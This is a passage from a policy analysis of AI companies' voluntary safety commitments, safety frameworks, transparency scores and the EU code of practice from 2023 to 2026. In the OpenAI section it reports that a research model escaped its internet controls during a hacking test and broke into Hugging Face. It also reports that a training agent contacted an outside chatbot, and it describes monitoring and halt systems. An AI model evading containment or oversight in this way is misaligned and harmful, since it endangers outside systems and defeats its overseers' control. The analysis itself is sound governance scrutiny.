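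The reasons recorded for the zeros on weight security suggest that the companies were in quite different situations. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. IBM and Nvidia sold security services of this kind to customers but didn't disclose whether they used them on their own models. It would be surprising if IBM used none of them. The scorers found nothing relevant for Stability AI. For OpenAI's zero on an insider threat programme, they cited an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". Hiring an investigator isn't the same as having a programme, but it makes it less likely that OpenAI was ignoring the problem.

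In a third kind of zero, a company did something and published it, but the scorers judged it insufficient. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones but got no red-teaming points, because it hadn't shown that the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, or that the external ones formed an organised programme. But Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge.

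No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities. The scorers read this loosely worded commitment strictly, and rejected OpenAI's claim to the point because the fund's description mentioned understanding AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact, which the commitment also lists. They were much more lenient on protecting children, where they accepted a partnership with a child-protection organisation such as Thorn. Meta got that point even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps whatever else a company was doing, and they question whether commitments as broad as this one mean anything.

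### Was disclosure part of the promise?

Wang and colleagues accept that some companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. They note that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, companies hadn't agreed to publish such evidence. They still think it fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the pledges were public and high-profile and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

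The White House text supports the researchers slightly more than they claim. Under the commitment on red-teaming, companies also agreed to "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures" in their reports. Silence about a model within scope would therefore break a promise on ten of the 30 indicators, three on red-teaming and seven on public reporting. A zero on any of these is a fair mark against a company, whatever it did in private. But 153 of the 224 zeros fall on the other twenty indicators, where companies promised to act but not to disclose what they did. For those, the case for disclosure rests on a view of what a public pledge ought to involve, which the companies never agreed to in writing.

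Disclosure is hardest to justify for weight security, where secrecy has a real purpose. Knowing which software guards the weights and who holds the keys could help a thief. Wang and colleagues concede that full transparency could weaken the security it describes. But they reply that for each of the three points, at least one company disclosed enough to earn it, so the others could presumably disclose as much at no extra risk.

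This argument is convincing up to a point, since knowing that an insider threat programme exists hardly helps a thief, who would expect one anyway. But a disclosure that is safe to publish also contains too little detail to prove much. Anthropic's point for its programme shows that the company says it has one, and an outsider can't tell from that whether the programme is "robust" or would catch anybody. Public statements can therefore separate companies that claim to protect their model weights from companies that claim nothing. To find out which claims are true, someone would have to inspect the protections in private and publish only a verdict.

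### The checks of 2024

In an earlier check, for the commitments' first anniversary in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about each commitment, and all but Inflection answered. She also asked outside researchers for comment.

Her findings mostly agree with the later scores. Wang and colleagues summarise them as showing progress on safety research and on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information, public reporting and rewards for outsiders who find flaws. But according to FedScoop's late-2024 article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, she also found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, the area in which companies later scored worst.

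The sample explains part of the difference, since the later study added nine companies and none of them earned a weight security point based on evidence. Yet even the original seven earned only 8 of their 21 possible points. The rest of the difference may well come from the method. Companies can tell a journalist about precautions they have never documented publicly, so some companies that scored zero may have had precautions in place. They can also exaggerate, and Heikkilä had no more access to their security arrangements than Wang and colleagues did.

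Transformer ran its own check that month, based mainly on Stein-Perlman's work. He judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounty programmes that arguably satisfied the wording but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. A yes-or-no indicator can't easily record this sort of weakness, and Microsoft got full marks for its bounties despite the exclusion.

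The two checks contradict each other on OpenAI. Stein-Perlman said OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, and counted this as a broken commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, one for expanding the programme to cover model issues. A rule change between July and the December cut-off could explain the difference, but the evidence cited for that point dates from 2023. Without that point, OpenAI would have tied with Anthropic for first place.

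Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that poor transparency made compliance hard to track. Outsiders didn't know exactly what companies' red-teaming tested for or what it found. Transparency had hardly improved by December 2024. That month, 17 months after Amazon signed the commitments, the Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, emailed the company's press office for a statement on its progress.

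Asking companies about their intentions was no more informative. After the 2024 presidential election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments under the new administration. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI pointed to two of its chief executive's tweets. The two companies that gave the clearest assurances had scored 37 and 40 per cent, while the three that avoided the question were all among the top four.

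None of these checks could show what the commitments had changed. FedScoop noted that many of the commitments covered work the companies were likely doing already. OpenAI's 25 points show that its published conduct matched the text well, but it might have earned most of those points without signing.

### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations, and each answers a difficulty they had met in scoring.

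The researchers want more precise wording, with a specific goal for each commitment and a statement of what evidence would show that a company had met it. None of the eight commitments specifies what conduct would be satisfactory. The researchers answer the objection that precision would make the commitments unreadable by suggesting that the details could go into an appendix. If the White House had published something like their criteria in 2023, many of the 117 disagreements between scorers would probably have been avoided, but the companies might have refused to sign.

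Wang and colleagues also want commitments that fit a company's place in the AI supply chain, meaning whether it trains models, builds products on other companies' models or runs the platforms where AI output circulates. Asking a company that develops no models to protect its model weights leads to an undeserved zero or an undeserved full score, and Palantir has received both. They cite as a better example the voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse that the White House obtained in 2024, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. However, companies with individually negotiated promises are harder to compare, and each can bargain for easier terms. To avoid most of these problems, Wang and colleagues suggest instead writing one set of commitments for each layer of the supply chain and stating which companies belong to it.

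The last recommendation is regular public reporting. For example, a company might report six months after signing what it had done about each commitment and whether it had changed anything as a result. A standard format would matter because companies that reported in their own way tended to give themselves too much credit. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the scorers had already credited that material under public reporting and counted only non-public information as sharing. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems.

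The best existing model Wang and colleagues found was a web page on which Anthropic lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. They add that the page doesn't establish whether Anthropic met their standard or the White House's. A report like this would turn many of the ambiguous zero scores into clear answers, since a company would have to either describe its insider threat programme or visibly leave the line blank. It would still be the company's own account. Wang and colleagues ask that disclosures be verifiable, but they don't propose who should verify them.

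## 2024 to 2026: safety frameworks and companies' own reports

Each Seoul signatory promised to publish a safety framework. The White House, G7 and Seoul texts came out of negotiations with governments, but each company writes its own framework. It chooses which dangers, tests and safeguards to include, and it can change any of them later.

### How a framework works

A safety framework specifies how a company will respond to its model's capabilities. OpenAI's model Astra went through this whole process in 2026.

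1. The company sets a capability threshold. OpenAI's top level for hacking is "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.
2. The company tests the model against the threshold. In August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. It ran more evaluations and announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model at that level.
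3. Crossing the threshold triggers safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower "High" level needs them before deployment. A Critical model needs them during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.
4. Somebody decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

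Outsiders can read the threshold and OpenAI's announcement that Astra had crossed it, but they have no part in the last step, since all three bodies belong to OpenAI.

Most thresholds are described in words, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts numbers in one of them. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It will also do so if AI progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate seen over at least three generations of models, provided that automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double that rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18.

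That is unusually exact for a safety framework, but an outsider would need Anthropic's internal figures to calculate it, and "plausible" leaves room for argument about the cause. The number can also change. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

### Who published one, and when

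Three companies published safety frameworks before they committed to doing so in Seoul. METR, the testing organisation, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Most of the other frameworks appeared shortly before the February 2025 deadline.

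METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies from twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight. Six had published no such policy when METR compiled the list: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. MiniMax and 01.AI signed too late to have much time before the deadline. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

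Even the most checkable promise in the Seoul text needed some interpretation. IBM and Samsung could both point to a document, but METR didn't count either as a framework for severe risks. xAI met the deadline with a draft that covered only unspecified future systems, and promised a revised version within three months. In May 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the three months had passed. Outsiders could check this without access to the company because the draft had given a date. xAI published the final version in August.

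### Clauses that pass and clauses that fail

The table lists a stronger and a weaker clause from each of the three best-known developers. The OpenAI clause on system cards (reports on a model's abilities and safety tests) is a paraphrase.

| Company | Clause | What an outsider can check | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | whether the report came out on time with the listed contents | whether its assessment of the risk is right |
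| Anthropic | a developer "should make a strong argument" that its safeguards hold | whether an argument exists | what makes an argument strong |
| OpenAI | publish evaluation results in a system card for its most advanced models | whether a released model has a card | how much the card has to contain |
| OpenAI | no deployment at the High level until risks are "sufficiently minimized" | whether OpenAI has declared the model High | how much risk may remain |
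| Google DeepMind | "Prepare proactive mitigation plans" for dangerous capability levels | very little, unless the plans come out | what the plans contain and who sees them |
| Google DeepMind | "Where required or appropriate, involve external parties" | whether a named outsider took part | when involvement is appropriate |

Anthropic's clause on Risk Reports does well on all seven questions. It specifies the company, the act and the interval. Each report must cover every model publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication, and must list any redactions. Any reader can judge whether a report is late, since the next one after the August 2026 report is due by February 2027.

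The clause is weaker for models that Anthropic uses only internally. A report covers them if Anthropic determines that they pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, or if it lets them do large-scale research without supervision. A separate analysis is due within 30 days of such a determination, but outsiders can't tell when Anthropic made it.

The "strong argument" is part of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. No such third-party body exists yet for the industry as a whole.

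OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized" has the same fault, which matters more here because the phrase sets the condition for releasing a model. If OpenAI released a model rated High and something went wrong, it could still say it had judged the remaining risk small enough.

The Google DeepMind clauses come from the company's summary page, *Frontier Safety*. The full text, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is the fourth version since May 2024. The April 2026 edition introduced a new kind of capability level and a tougher security standard that covers insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes both changes as improvements but finds that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgment.

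### How graders have compared them

METR's survey sets passages from the twelve policies side by side without scoring them. The policies cover much the same topics: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, conditions for stopping, and the timing of tests. In METR's comparison of the first three, every company also said it intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. The policies agree more closely than the ethics codes of 2019 did, since they share a procedure as well as a list of values. But the companies have not converged on conduct, because each sets its own thresholds.

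Stelling and colleagues, whose 2025 study found the commitments too vague to verify, also scored the twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. They calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 per cent.

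Even an imaginary company that borrowed from all twelve would miss nearly half the available marks. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, specified the capabilities that would make it pause development, or looked systematically for dangers nobody had thought of yet. The first two gaps make the frameworks less testable. Marks are given for what a framework contains, not for what the company does, so a low score doesn't show that a company behaves dangerously.

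The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct. Independent experts grade companies in six domains, including their safety frameworks, how they assess risk, and how much they share with the public. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the best overall grade, a C+. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reported that seven experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition, and that Anthropic led in five of the six domains. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported the institute's view that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with "existential" threats.

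Experts can give a weak policy a low grade, which a yes-or-no indicator doesn't allow. But another panel might grade differently. The institute also campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which is a reason to read the experts' comments as well as the grades. In both exercises, Anthropic ranked at or near the top but still drew much criticism.

### What companies tell the OECD

The OECD's reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code asks organisations to describe in their own words how they follow it. The questionnaire has seven sections:

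- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting publicly on advanced systems
- governance and handling of incidents
- marking AI-made content
- research on safety and societal risks
- work that benefits people around the world

Twenty organisations answered in the first round, and the OECD put their answers online. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, many Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT, and some much smaller firms. Taking part is voluntary and nobody audits the answers, so they show what an organisation is willing to state in public.

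The OECD analysed the twenty submissions in September 2025, in *How are AI developers managing risks?* It found that organisations combined technical safeguards, adversarial testing and AI tools to evaluate and reduce risks. The larger technology companies had more developed practices, especially for risks to society as a whole. Tools that show where content came from, such as watermarks and cryptographic signatures, were still uncommon outside a few large firms.

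The finding on watermarks is probably the most reliable, because companies had good reason to report any tool they had. The finding that large companies are more advanced is harder to interpret, because large companies also have more staff to fill in questionnaires, and an organisation that does little about risk can choose not to answer.

The OECD scheme supplies the standard format that Wang and colleagues had recommended, but companies answer in prose, which makes it easy to answer without saying much. An earlier example is the progress report that OpenAI (2025) prepared for the Paris summit. Its security section calls the company "a leader in AI security" and lists strict access controls, internal and external penetration testing, and a bug bounty. An outsider could confirm the bug bounty from its public rules but would have to take OpenAI's word for the access controls.

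### A transparency score that rose and fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is narrower. It measures only whether a company discloses certain facts, not whether the company is safe. These facts include where its training data came from, how much computing power it used and how people use the model. Each of the 100 yes-or-no indicators is worth one point.

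| Edition | Companies | Average score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

Scores rose in 2024 after the researchers began inviting companies to submit reports, which led several to disclose things for the first time. By the end of 2025, scores had lost most of that gain. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

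Part of the 18-point fall comes from changes in method. The third edition had new and often harder indicators, and it added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The averages therefore aren't exactly comparable, and the fall overstates how much a typical company reduced its disclosure. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, though IBM has less to lose than the leading laboratories if rivals learn how it trains its models.

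In METR's view, though, IBM has no safety framework. A company can be very open about its models without committing to when it would stop work on them.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Some of the clearest promises disappeared in this period. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, Google published principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

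The weapons entry clearly ruled out some work. If Google had signed a contract to build a missile guidance system, anyone who learned of it could have said that Google had broken its pledge. Other cases were borderline, since a system that helps to choose targets could have other purposes. Google had also said from the start that it would keep working with the military in other areas.

Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, the day Google DeepMind published the second version of its safety framework. In the new principles, Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. The principles don't rule out any particular product, so the only question about the missile contract would now be whether the oversight was appropriate.

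Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the change in a blog post by citing a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch responded that when a company abandons its own red lines, it shows why voluntary principles can't replace regulation. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people.

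The two sides disagree partly about whether democracies need military AI and partly about how firmly a company should be held to its pledges. Someone could accept that democracies need military AI and still think a pledge is worth little if the company drops it when it becomes hard to keep. The 2018 list had no end date and no procedure for changing it, so Google broke no stated rule by deleting it.

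Krishan's summary of the Summer 2026 index is that the industry, not just Google, was "reversing its military bans". He also gives an example of how hard it can be to check the limits that remain. Press reports had linked Anthropic's technology to a strike on a girls' school in Iran. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use wouldn't violate the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. If the company can't find out how its system was used, an outsider is unlikely to be able to.

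### Anthropic gives up a promise to stop

For more than two years, Anthropic's framework contained the strongest promise in any company's safety framework, and it didn't depend on what anyone else did. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summarized this promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels.

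Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, split that promise into steps that Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations include the "strong argument" at each threshold, and Anthropic says in the current text that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds some commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that competitors are taking similar care. Anthropic describes these commitments as "necessarily high-level and limited".

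Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on every leading developer. If one company pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The world may then be less safe than if the company had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

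Anthropic changed the promise before keeping it required a great sacrifice, which is the obvious objection to the new version. A promise to stop regardless of competitors matters only when competitors don't stop, and Anthropic has now exempted that case.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, describes creating "forcing functions" as one of the main goals in 2023. If a company has declared that it can't safely train a model until certain protections exist, its staff have a reason to build them quickly, but only if they believe the company would hold the model back.

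*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, narrowly supports Anthropic's change to its commitments. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. But it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reports that came with it. It also notes that those reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

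Anthropic's policy has become less restrictive, but its new reports and procedures are much easier to check than the old promise was. Besides publishing Risk Reports, Anthropic will share unredacted copies with at least 200 employees, protect staff who report breaches, and pay for a third-party review about once a year. That review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could find that Anthropic had followed every procedure without judging whether its models were safe.

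Anthropic must get external review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's redactions would stop a reader from judging its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its chief executive, its policy officer, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, can each declare a report too heavily redacted. The trust can also request a review at any time. Otherwise, Anthropic will "work toward" outside review as a regular practice.

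Anthropic hopes that its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, will take over as the source of pressure. The goals are "not hard commitments", though some are specific. One from February 2026 was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing the method with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal had a deadline and a measure of success, and readers can check in the archived wording that neither changed, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

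Readers can also track the policy itself, because Anthropic (2026) publishes each of the five versions from February to July 2026 with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Anthropic can still revise the policy as easily as before, but the marked-up copies make it difficult to do so unnoticed.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy in force said only that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments didn't cover. Anthropic's chief executive still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), so the pause applies to releases and not research. It is some evidence that a company can hold back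 without a binding promise. But without such a promise, outsiders can't predict the next pause, or point to a broken commitment if there isn't one.

### OpenAI, from a scorecard to 35 seconds

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical for each kind of risk, before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release only models with a "post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below". OpenAI did the scoring itself, but anyone could have spotted a breach if it had released a model with a published post-mitigation score of "high".

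The April 2025 version dropped the low and medium levels and allowed OpenAI to release a High model once its risks were "sufficiently minimized". It also removed persuasion, such as mass-producing political propaganda, from the list of tracked risks. OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on the most severe harms, and that its usage policies and other rules were a better way to deal with persuasion. A new clause let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

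Ten months after that clause appeared, Anthropic made a similar but stronger argument about competitors. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. He pointed out that OpenAI's own list of changes left out the removal of a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. Readers who relied on the company's summary wouldn't have known about everything that had been removed, though OpenAI could reply that the new levels were better defined.

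In July 2026 the framework failed in a way neither version had provided for. During an internal test of hacking ability, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release got around the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. A framework that adds safeguards after a model crosses a threshold can't help if the company doesn't realise the model is close to one.

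OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework, saying that most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. It also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and uses about a fifth more computing power. There was also a dispute that month over who was doing this work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework gives outsiders no way to check which account is right.

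OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, asks for more but promises less. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run, like those regulators expect for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI thinks structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. But it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", a goal with no deadline.

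OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, has the most exact wording. A detailed summary in the Japanese press, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes its three stages. During research, models train without an internet connection, and OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's chat system and source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on filters. On public release, OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models and investigations of misuse. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

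OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that can stop any research job. The system "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", and it also stops the models if it breaks down itself. The delay comes from how the system rechecks each job's permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

This statement is more specific than "sufficiently minimized". It names an act, a set of systems and a time limit, which a halt taking 36 seconds would exceed. But the halts happen inside OpenAI's research computers, so outsiders can't see evidence of them and no one judges whether they meet the limit. The statement also only describes how the system works now, so OpenAI could change the system without breaking its word.

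The 35-second limit also covers only the last part of an emergency, because it starts with the decision to intervene and does nothing to speed up that decision. On 20 September an agent in training found a fault in the network settings and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to look into it three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. Most of that time passed between the first human check and the halt. OpenAI's other change matters more here, because the job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

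The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the July breach, so outside scrutiny of OpenAI's research systems is possible. An auditor could check the 35-second figure with much less work, by ordering halts at times OpenAI's engineers didn't expect and publishing how long each one took.

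## 2025 and 2026: voluntary wording enters law

Until August 2025, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked embarrassment but rarely a penalty. The European Union and California have since placed legal duties on the largest developers, and both borrowed practices that companies first adopted voluntarily. Some of the wording became much more exact, but usually not the criteria for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

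### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones. These providers must test their models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and maintain "an adequate level" of cybersecurity.

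Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not specify how many days count as an undue delay. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission on 10 July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and may show that it does so by other suitable methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not immunity. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

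Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, signs the code and a rival doesn't, and each company's model then causes a serious cybersecurity breach. Larkfield has promised to report within five days of learning of its model's involvement, while the law requires the rival only to report "without undue delay". If the rival reports on the twentieth day, it can argue that the delay was justified, but the regulator can reply that other companies agreed to report within five. The code could therefore affect how regulators interpret the law even for companies that never signed.

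On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the Act is high on obligation and low on precision, and the code is closer to the reverse. This is an odd arrangement, because the voluntary text contains the exact wording and the law gives companies a reason to follow it.

### Three drafts and a final text

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The March draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had 16 commitments that applied only to models with systemic risk, while the final text has ten.

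The March draft also contained no key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure how well a signatory is doing. The drafters told readers not to expect any in the final version, and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. In terms of the checklist, they chose evidence over thresholds. The final version then cut detail on what a company's safety framework should contain and gave more weight to general principles, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out. The firm suggests that the Commission may hope companies will reach a consensus of their own.

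Critics disagreed about whether the code was too strict or too weak. The industry association CCIA Europe called it overly prescriptive and said it went beyond the Act. A group of members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss, said it narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty. They also complained that most providers had reportedly seen the full text of the final draft, while Parliament had no say on significant late changes (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). The two sides could both be right, since a text can set strict deadlines for reports and still leave companies wide discretion over what counts as a risk.

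The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must find another way to show that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The list omits Meta, which said in July 2025 that it would not sign, and the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eight signed the whole EU code and one signed part of it. The legal consequences attached to similar practices probably deterred some companies, although several of the others may have no model that needs the code.

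### Exact deadlines and company-made limits

The safety chapter is much more specific about procedure than any earlier code. A company must finalize its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days. It must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months and attach a list of changes to every update.

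The company must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did and not just how it scored. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late.

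The EU code sets a measurable standard even for security, where the White House commitments had asked for an "appropriately secure environment" for model weights. It requires protection against outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, according to the copy of the text hosted by the Future of Life Institute. A company could test its defenses by hiring such a team to try to break in.

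The code is much less exact about how much risk is too much. Each company must define "appropriate" tiers of systemic risk, in terms of what its model can do, and may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also justify its choices to a regulator and leave a safety margin. These requirements improve on the Seoul commitments, but the tiers can still differ between companies, and the safety margin also need only be "appropriate".

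The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. This rules out measures that are only for show, but "suitable" is also vague, so an engineer still could not use the definition to decide whether blocking nine dangerous requests in ten was appropriate. The code defines "best practice" as whatever the providers of the models it covers accept as best, so that standard changes with industry practice. Many clauses, however, demand the "state of the art", which the code places above best practice.

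The public may see less under this code than under the Seoul text. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information. The outsiders who can check these commitments are therefore usually officials at the AI Office.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, is devoted to interpreting one of the ten commitments, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It concentrates on the measure that defines four kinds of responsibility, because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It analyzes the wording literally, then in light of the surrounding law and the rule's purpose, and ends with a detailed checklist for companies. Voluntary codes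 seldom receive such detailed interpretation. Nobody has produced a comparable official reading of "protecting children" in the White House commitments, for example.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to models for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* adds that the Office can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. The regulation that sets the procedure for tests and fines came into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

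The Commission had called private discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". Some thought this approach too quiet. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, said Europe had met the first autonomous intrusion by an AI with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office was also small for the task. Some months earlier, 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

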